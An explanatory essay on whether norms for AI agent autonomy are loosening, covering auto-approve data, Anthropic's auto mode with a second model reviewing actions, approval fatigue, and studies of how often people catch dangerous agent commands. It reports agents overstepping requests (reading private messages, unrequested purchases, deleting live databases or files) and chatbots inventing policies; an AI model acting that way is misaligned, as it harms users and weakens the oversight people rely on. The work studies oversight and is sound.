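# Race to the Bottom or Race to the Top: How Norms for AI Autonomy Spread

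## What are autonomy norms, and what would it mean for them to race up or down?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. Anyone who deploys one must decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. An autonomy norm is the level of freedom that people in a field treat as usual and acceptable. Researchers disagree about how these norms will change as agents spread. Some expect human checking to keep declining, because firms that skip it will outcompete firms that don't. Others expect firms to become more careful, because careless firms lose money and customers.

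Suppose two online shops sell the same shoes and use the same refund agent, with the same model, instructions and tools. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. At one shop an employee then approves or rejects the payment, while at the other the money goes out at once. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a difference like this takes roughly one line of code. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a support agent whose tool for cancelling orders has an approval setting. When the setting is on, the agent pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation.

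The shops are deployers, the organisations or people that put an agent to work and decide what it may do. OpenAI is a developer, a company that builds AI models or agents. Developers matter here because they choose the defaults and write the manuals. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises keeping a person involved in large refunds, cancelled orders and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The cautious shop is following that advice, but OpenAI presents the caution as temporary.

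Autonomy in this sense depends on what an agent is permitted to do, not what it is able to do, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy from lowest to highest by the user's role: an operator who plans and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives direction while the agent leads, an approver, and an observer. Even an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

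In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil present a review procedure based on the same distinction. Reviewers grade what a system can do on a five-step scale, and that grade is the ceiling on what it may do. They then decide how much to allow by weighing the possible damage, whether people can reverse it, and who answers for it. The company keeps both systems in the paper one step below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt downstream systems. The other helps oil field engineers and may only advise, since nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. This is an example of a commercial firm choosing restraint, though two projects at one company don't show how common that is.

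According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A rising score on such a test is weak evidence that anyone has given agents more freedom.

One shop's setting is a policy, and it becomes a norm when managers who choose the opposite have to justify it. If most shops keep an employee on refunds, a manager who removes that employee has to explain the decision to a boss, an insurer or an angry customer. Once most shops have dropped the step, a manager has to justify the expense of still paying for it.

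### The downward thesis

Suppose the bold shop issues refunds in seconds and saves the wages of the people who used to approve them. It advertises instant refunds and trims its prices. The cautious shop loses customers and eventually changes its own setting to match. A third shop that still requires approval now pays wages that its rivals do not, and human review becomes unaffordable. This can happen even if none of the managers thinks it wise. It is a race to the bottom if each shop lowers its safeguards because the others did, and all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together.

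*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts something like this for the whole economy. It argues that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those willing to cede substantial control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. The paper's reasons are that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions than people, that they don't tire, that firms can copy them for the price of computing, and that they mostly escape the taxes and rules that apply to human labour. The argument is based on the incentives firms would face once AI can do most cognitive work, not on cases of firms that kept their oversight and were worse off for it.

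Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sees the process already under way inside AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, explain it with Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* grows. Suppose a refund takes a person eight minutes to investigate and two to approve. Removing the approval step would save a fifth of the time. Once an agent can investigate in seconds, the process is about five times faster, and a faster agent would barely improve it further. Removing the person's approval would now save nearly all the remaining time.

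Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude sessions there spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The figure shows that the delay comes from waiting for people, but it overstates the cost of that delay, because an idle session costs little and one engineer can keep many open. Pistillo and colleagues also use Anthropic's figures on review, in which automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50.

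### The upward thesis

The same two shops could instead start a race to the top, in which safer practice wins customers, staff or contracts and rivals raise their own safeguards to keep up. In this version, the bold shop's agent pays fraudsters and turns away honest customers, some of whom complain in public. Business clients begin to ask who approves payments, and specify in their contracts who must do so. After a few years, a shop without proper controls cannot get their business.

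Examples of the first step are easy to find. Fortune recalled that Air Canada's chatbot had told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and that the payments company Klarna had reversed its plan to replace all its human customer service agents after complaints that its chatbot made things up. Klarna's reversal also shows the second step, in which customers notice and a firm changes course, but neither case shows a whole field raising its standard.

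Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the market argument most plainly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At the end of Part II they write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Just before this, they say there will always be a temptation to let AI systems complete larger tasks end to end, but predict that the added risk will act as a natural check on giving up too much control. Just after, they say that regulation can and should strengthen both organisations' ability to keep people in charge and their need to do so.

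They also don't think that markets always manage this. In Part III they say races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common in the history of industry, citing steamboats, mines and meatpacking among their examples. They attribute these races to companies' ability to push the costs of poor safety onto others. Their hopeful example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as conservative, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks. But the example covers only a handful of companies, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so it is better evidence for markets working together with a regulator than for markets alone.

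The sentence in Part II has another problem. It is about errors that are frequent enough, and costly enough to the deployer, to spoil the business case. As agents become more reliable, such errors become a weaker check on deployment. An agent that goes badly wrong once in a hundred thousand refunds may be very profitable and still do a lot of harm when it fails, especially if the harm falls on someone other than the deployer.

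Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had worked through the conditions for developers six years earlier. Section 1.3 gives the standard economic argument that markets reward safety: buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay less for the unsafe ones or avoid them, and a company that sells them loses its reputation. Section 1.4 explains that this incentive may be too weak for AI, because buyers cannot inspect a complex model, the companies themselves may misjudge its risks, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything.

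Competition makes matters worse, as section 2 of the paper explains. A company that spends less on safety moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens its rivals' expected places, so they cut safety spending too, and the companies end up in much the same order as before, with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would gain by cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not behave this way because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They also name five things that make cooperation more likely: trust between the companies, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and heavy shared losses if everybody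 cheats. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, so they acknowledge that it examines the more pessimistic cases.

### Looser is not the same as less safe

Neither camp expects human approval of every action to survive, and they disagree mainly over what will replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most settings such approval either becomes a formality or loses to a less safe competitor. They expect other forms of control instead: audits, monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour looks wrong, narrow access rights, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour at all, because it will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex.

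There are good reasons to doubt that an approval button ensures effective oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who get too many requests may start approving them by habit, and that a firm may keep a person in the chain just to absorb the blame. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends pausing the agent only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs. It calls for better support for overseers rather than fewer overseers.

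A shop employee who clicks "approve" on refunds six hundred times a day may catch very few bad ones. An agent that pays small refunds on its own has more autonomy, but could well be safer if its daily total is capped, someone reads its log, and a person decides the large ones. A field that drops approvals is therefore racing to the bottom only if it puts nothing adequate in their place.

### Developers, deployers and imitators

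Three forces could move the norm, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish them. The first is competition among developers to sell agents. If users dislike permission prompts, in which an agent asks for approval before acting, a developer can win them over with a product that asks less often. Deployers who keep the default settings then give their agents a little more autonomy without having decided to. The second is competition among deployers, who sell products such as shoes or insurance and loosen their agents' settings to save time or wages. The third is imitation, which doesn't require competition. A city library has no rivals, but its director may let an agent act unsupervised because every other library at a conference seemed to be doing so.

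Askell and colleagues write about developers, who compete to be first with a new kind of system. A shop that uses AI to handle refunds competes on cost and service instead. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about deployers, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to deploy AI worry them more than races to develop its methods. The companies that Pistillo and colleagues describe both develop and deploy AI. These companies expect an early lead to compound as their models help to build the next ones. A retailer can't expect that advantage, so evidence from inside AI companies should be applied to ordinary firms with caution.

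The remedies also depend on the cause. A safer default from the developer affects deployers who never open the settings, but does little about a retailer determined to cut costs. If firms are copying each other, a study finding no gain from auto-approve (the setting that lets an agent act without asking about each action) might not slow its spread, but one admired firm that tightened its controls might lead others to do the same.

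### What the outcome turns on

An example with invented figures illustrates most of the conditions. Suppose approval costs a shop $1 per refund request and catches one wrong decision per hundred requests, and each wrong decision does $150 of harm on average. Approval then prevents $1.50 of harm for each dollar spent. If all the harm falls on the shop, it will drop approval only if it loses more than 50 cents' worth of business per request to a rival offering instant refunds. The size of the rival's advantage therefore matters a great deal, and a small one may not lead any shop to drop approval.

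Now suppose that customers who give up without complaining bear $90 of each $150 in harm. The step then saves the shop only 60 cents for each dollar it spends, so the shop drops the step even without competition. Firms may loosen their controls because others bear much of the harm, so loosening alone does not prove that competition drove them to it.

How much falls on the shop depends partly on the observability of safety, or how well outsiders can tell a careful deployment from a careless one. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, where people can easily trace a crash to the product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the feeds cause. Refund agents are somewhere in between, because a customer knows that the shop refused the refund but not whether a person looked at the request.

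The remaining condition is who sets the rules. A legislature, a court, a large buyer or a developer choosing a default can change the shop's calculation by making it pay the $90, or by requiring every shop to keep the same step so that no rival gains by dropping it.

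## How much autonomy do people give AI agents, and is it rising?

Programmers now let coding agents do more without asking permission than they did a year ago. Some of the increase comes from users' own choices, and some from Anthropic, which changed the default setting of its coding agent in August 2026. We have much less evidence about other kinds of work. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies that run the agents hold the usage records. These companies also profit when their agents look capable. Axios, in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors.

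### Auto-approve in Claude Code

The most detailed study so far is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected the data in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

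Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent needs more correction. It is also unclear whether experienced users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

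These figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, so they don't show that people in general became more willing to delegate. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to delegate from the start, and those who disliked working this way probably gave up long before their 750th session.

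The average rate of auto-approval can fall even while every user auto-approves more often. Suppose newcomers use auto-approve in 20% of sessions and veterans in 40%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall rate is 30%. If new users raise the newcomers' share of sessions to three quarters, the rate drops to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. This makes the data hard to interpret, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

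### How long agents work alone

Anthropic also measured how long turns last. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because of the new users, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

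The length of a turn is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model shortens a turn and a slow test lengthens it, but neither changes how much freedom the agent has. An agent that works for 45 minutes in an isolated copy of a project has less autonomy, in the sense that matters here, than one that is allowed to delete a live database, even if the deletion takes only five seconds.

Still, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that users were gradually trusting them with more. Gradual improvements to the product could also explain the steady rise, and Anthropic lists them as a possible cause. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their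 hardest tasks doubled. Some of that fall may have come from the agent making fewer mistakes, not from greater trust.

### Agents that other companies build

The study's other data set covers agents that Anthropic's customers build using its API, which lets their software send requests to Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and some of those may have taken place in tests.

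Claude made these judgements because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the records. When Anthropic checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 73% as an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

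People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Deployers may relax their oversight where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows. Either way, step-by-step approval would probably decline if deployers gave agents more complex work, even if nobody's attitude changed. The data cover a single period, so they can't show whether this has happened.

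### Users who turned the prompts off

By the summer, many Claude Code users had stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about Bash, the program that runs typed commands. The 62% includes anyone who did so even once, so the 25% is a better guide to what people usually do. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 20% and 40% in the February study, which split users by experience and counted sessions with full auto-approve.

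Settings files show the trend more clearly. Users can write a rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data out just as easily as a typed command. Some people who wrote one may not have realised how much they were permitting, since it sounds narrower.

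This is the clearest published sign that users themselves were loosening their controls over time. It probably overstates how quickly they did so, because a rule stays in the file until someone removes it, so the share of people who have ever written one tends to rise.

Users who kept permission prompts on rarely refused a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate in March, and the rate was 97% in August. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so many people who routinely approve individual commands still control what the agent sets out to do.

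### A new default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which serve individuals and smaller organisations (Hall, 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

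Auto mode gives an agent more autonomy than manual approval does, but less than bypassing the checks. It therefore loosens control for users who used to approve every command and tightens it for those who used to bypass the checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. Anthropic defends the new default by citing tests in which the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and figures on users' output.

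In late October Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most of its other Claude apps, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change had mainly affected programmers until then, but it now also reaches people who use Claude for documents, spreadsheets and other office work.

Anthropic gave administrators at large customers more time to review the change. In August it left auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan and for companies that reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider, and it planned to make auto mode their default the following month. In Claude Code this seems to have happened in late September. timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginner's guide in Chinese, wrote that an update on 25 September made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, also described it in November as the default on every plan. Anthropic's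 product manual, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onward.

In the other Claude apps, Enterprise customers may still be on the old setting. Anthropic promised in October to email their administrators before changing it, and the November entries in its *Release notes* do not mention a change. They also show that Anthropic treats customers differently by size. A new feature that lets users hand Claude a stream of related work stays off for Enterprise customers until an account owner turns it on, but for eligible Team customers it starts turning on automatically from 9 December unless an owner opts out.

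Administrators can also set a default for everyone in their organisation or disable auto mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Management decides the level of autonomy at a company like that, while Anthropic effectively decides it at a small firm where nobody opens the settings.

The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, a session ran without approval prompts only if someone had turned them off, but now the user may just have left the settings alone. If Anthropic reports next year that most sessions run without human approval, that will mostly reflect its own choice of default. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would be better evidence of what people want.

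### Bigger tasks in Codex

The total amount of work agents do has clearly grown. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI researchers and academics, two of them paid contractors, wrote the study using the company's usage data. It compares people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's staff. It mostly measures the share of output tokens, the small units of text a model generates, that came from Codex rather than the chatbot ChatGPT.

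| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex share of output tokens | Codex users who ran several agents at once during a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 33% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% | 89% |

The first two columns differ so much because a small number of people use agents very heavily. Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens among engineers at outside organisations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. An agent also writes far more text to finish a programming job than a chatbot does to answer a question. So the 63.3% does not mean that organisations give most of their AI work to agents. It also does not measure how much agents may do without approval, because an agent that asked before every step would add to the token count in the same way.

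OpenAI's staff shifted to Codex much more than its customers did. The legal and recruiting departments barely used it in January, but it accounted for about 20% of their tokens in early April and roughly 75% within another month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. Johnston and colleagues think this may show what other firms will do once the obstacles are gone, but they warn that OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting because its staff know the models well and face no limits on use.

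The study also estimates the size of the tasks people give agents. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours; by May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A model estimated these times using a 0.1% sample of individuals who had let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes the estimates as directional, not exact.

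A twelvefold increase is too large to be noise, but some of it may come from people using Codex more. Suppose one request in a hundred is a full day's work. A user who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that large, and a user who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. As people made more requests, the share of users with a day-length request would rise sharply even if the typical request stayed the same. People can also supervise a large task closely, although few would want to approve every step.

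The figures on running time are harder to reconcile with close supervision. Johnston and colleagues added up how long each person's agents were active in a day, counting simultaneous agents separately. On 11 June, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours for the top 1%, more than one person could watch in a day. The top 1% figure had risen nearly 88% since early April. Outside OpenAI the totals were much lower, but for the heaviest 1% of users they rose by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals.

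Anthropic's staff are in a similar position. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many responded by building tools to monitor the agents. At both developers, then, people can no longer check everything their agents do, whatever the permission settings.

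### A small rise in collaborative use

Data from the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of what people do with Claude, seem to point the other way. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user mostly hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work back and forth, or the user is learning or checking something. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition, compared a week in February with data from the previous November. Augmentation had risen slightly on the Claude.ai chat site, and automation had fallen sharply in the API data. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a task outright, the opposite of what the Claude Code figures might suggest.

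A change in who was using the chat site may account for much of this. Programmers were moving their work to Claude Code. If the people who delegate most leave the chat site, the remaining conversations look more collaborative, even when delegation is rising across all products. Over the same three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, as students took holidays and more casual users joined. The fall in delegation on the API is harder to explain. Claude Code splits one job into many small calls, and the index labels each as a separate task, so a shift toward coding agents changes what the index counts.

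The same edition found that chat users were granting Claude more autonomy while also collaborating with it slightly more. Both can be true because autonomy in the index means how much Claude decides, not whether a person approves its actions. A user who lets Claude choose a holiday route and then spends an hour discussing it could score high on both autonomy and collaboration. Anthropic produces the autonomy score by having Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation.

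In the latest edition of the index, dated 26 June 2026, Anthropic compared its products, scoring autonomy from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations using Anthropic's Sonnet model, so the product probably matters more than the model. But part of the difference may come from the users, since people who write blog posts with a coding agent are probably already comfortable delegating.

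Anthropic has since merged chat and Cowork, for individual subscribers in September and for large customers in October, as its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) describes. A conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude continues as an agent if the task requires running code or working with files. More people will therefore use an agent without choosing to.

### Agents outside coding

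Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Some other uses are growing quickly. In the API data behind the March index, the shares of sales outreach and of automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled in three months. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of people using Codex mainly for things other than programming grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. But Codex began as a tool for programmers, so these groups were very small at first. In the legal departments of outside organisations, Codex still produced only 1.9% of the average user's tokens.

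The AI search company Perplexity has studied agents not designed for coding. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people used Perplexity's browser agent for many purposes, including shopping, travel, study and job hunting. Yang and colleagues (2026) compared similar tasks on Perplexity's search product and on Computer, the company's more autonomous agent. Computer did much more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. These results show that people want to delegate tasks other than programming, though they too come from a company's records of its own products.

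Research that relies less on vendors' records suggests more limited autonomy. Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that Anthropic cites, found that the agents practitioners had in use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions from open-source programmers and found that users often corrected their agents. The survey is old for a fast-moving field, and neither study can show whether autonomy is rising.

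Other professions may be slower than programmers to give agents more autonomy. A programmer can run an agent's code, see whether it works and undo the change before it affects any customer. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will follow, and notes that the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine or finance.

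## Does less human approval make agents less safe?

Removing human approval makes an agent less safe only if that approval was preventing harm. Approving each step seems to prevent little harm, at least as most programmers do it now, so the spread of auto-approve is not in itself a race to the bottom. But the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative, and other research suggests people can review agents much better under different conditions.

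### Why approval becomes a formality

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless. If 97 in 100 are safe, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. The rejected plans don't prove that users review plans more carefully either, since people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler solution.

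There are still good reasons to expect people to pay less attention to prompts than to plans. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes it in terms the user understands. A prompt interrupts the user for approval of one command, and dozens more may follow. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, the user would spend more than five hours reading for each dangerous command caught. Most people would stop reading closely long before that, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue.

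For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they read requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If that is accurate, people save their attention for the requests that matter, and skimming the rest does little harm.

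A larger survey is less reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they check the code an agent writes and the actions it asks to take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

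Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The researchers also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or extra safeguards. Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so they can't show how many dangerous actions get through.

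### What Anthropic's testers missed

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how often people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Automated checking caught far more of the same commands.

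This is better evidence than the 97% approval rate, because every tester faced a command they should have refused. The testers may have been less careful than real users, since they were not working on their own code and had little to lose if something went wrong. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Still, real users would have to catch dangerous commands at nearly four times the testers' rate to stop half of them.

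The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but some of it may come from differences between testers. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database.

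This comparison is weaker than the tester study. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who used it may have differed from those who kept the prompts, and they may have done different work. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample. If the safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 40 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per thousand and 0.96 auto-mode sessions per thousand. Auto mode would then be more dangerous, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions involved serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

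Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but its choice of comparison is probably the bigger problem. Both the study and the session data compare automated checking with a person answering a stream of prompts, which is a weak form of human review. Neither compares automated checking with a person who sees only the few risky actions, or with a colleague whose job is to check them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

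### When people do better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

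That is far better than 13.6%, probably because the prompts described each action in plain language and there were only 18 of them. The tasks are not equivalent, since refusing a lounge pass takes no technical knowledge. Some of the seven actions were also arguably helpful. For example, about nine in ten people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it.

Another group saw only ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went too far, because a model automatically approved eight of the routine actions. If fatigue were the main problem, these people should have done better, but they blocked 53.9%. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people answer the rest more carefully. It doesn't refute approval fatigue, because eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

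A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time, more often than either of the other groups. Choosing "ask" seems to have felt cautious to them without making them much more careful. However, Yan assigned some of this group's members after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

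Public accounts of accidents show what can happen without effective review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, with some overlap. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be undone. People post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so the reports don't show how common such accidents are. They also don't show that a prompt would have prevented the accidents, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused.

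### How oversight wears down the overseer

Researchers who study people and machines described this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves operators to monitor a process and take over when it fails, but the skills they need to take over deteriorate when they don't use them.

Later researchers studied complacency, in which an operator checks an automated system too rarely and misses its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of systems that almost never fail tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

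People will therefore probably get worse at catching agents' mistakes as agents improve, but better agents can still do less harm overall. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands and its user stops 17, so 83 get through. If a better agent attempts only 10 and its complacent user stops 5% of them, nine or ten get through. The second user stops a much smaller share, but far less harm occurs unless the remaining failures are much more serious.

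Mitchell and colleagues apply this history to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so people rely on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent summary. People also get less practice because the agent does the work, which makes them less able to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may end up training agents to produce confident summaries that tired people approve.

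More skilled people seem to be better at overseeing agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden error. The six beginners fixed 17% of these errors and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

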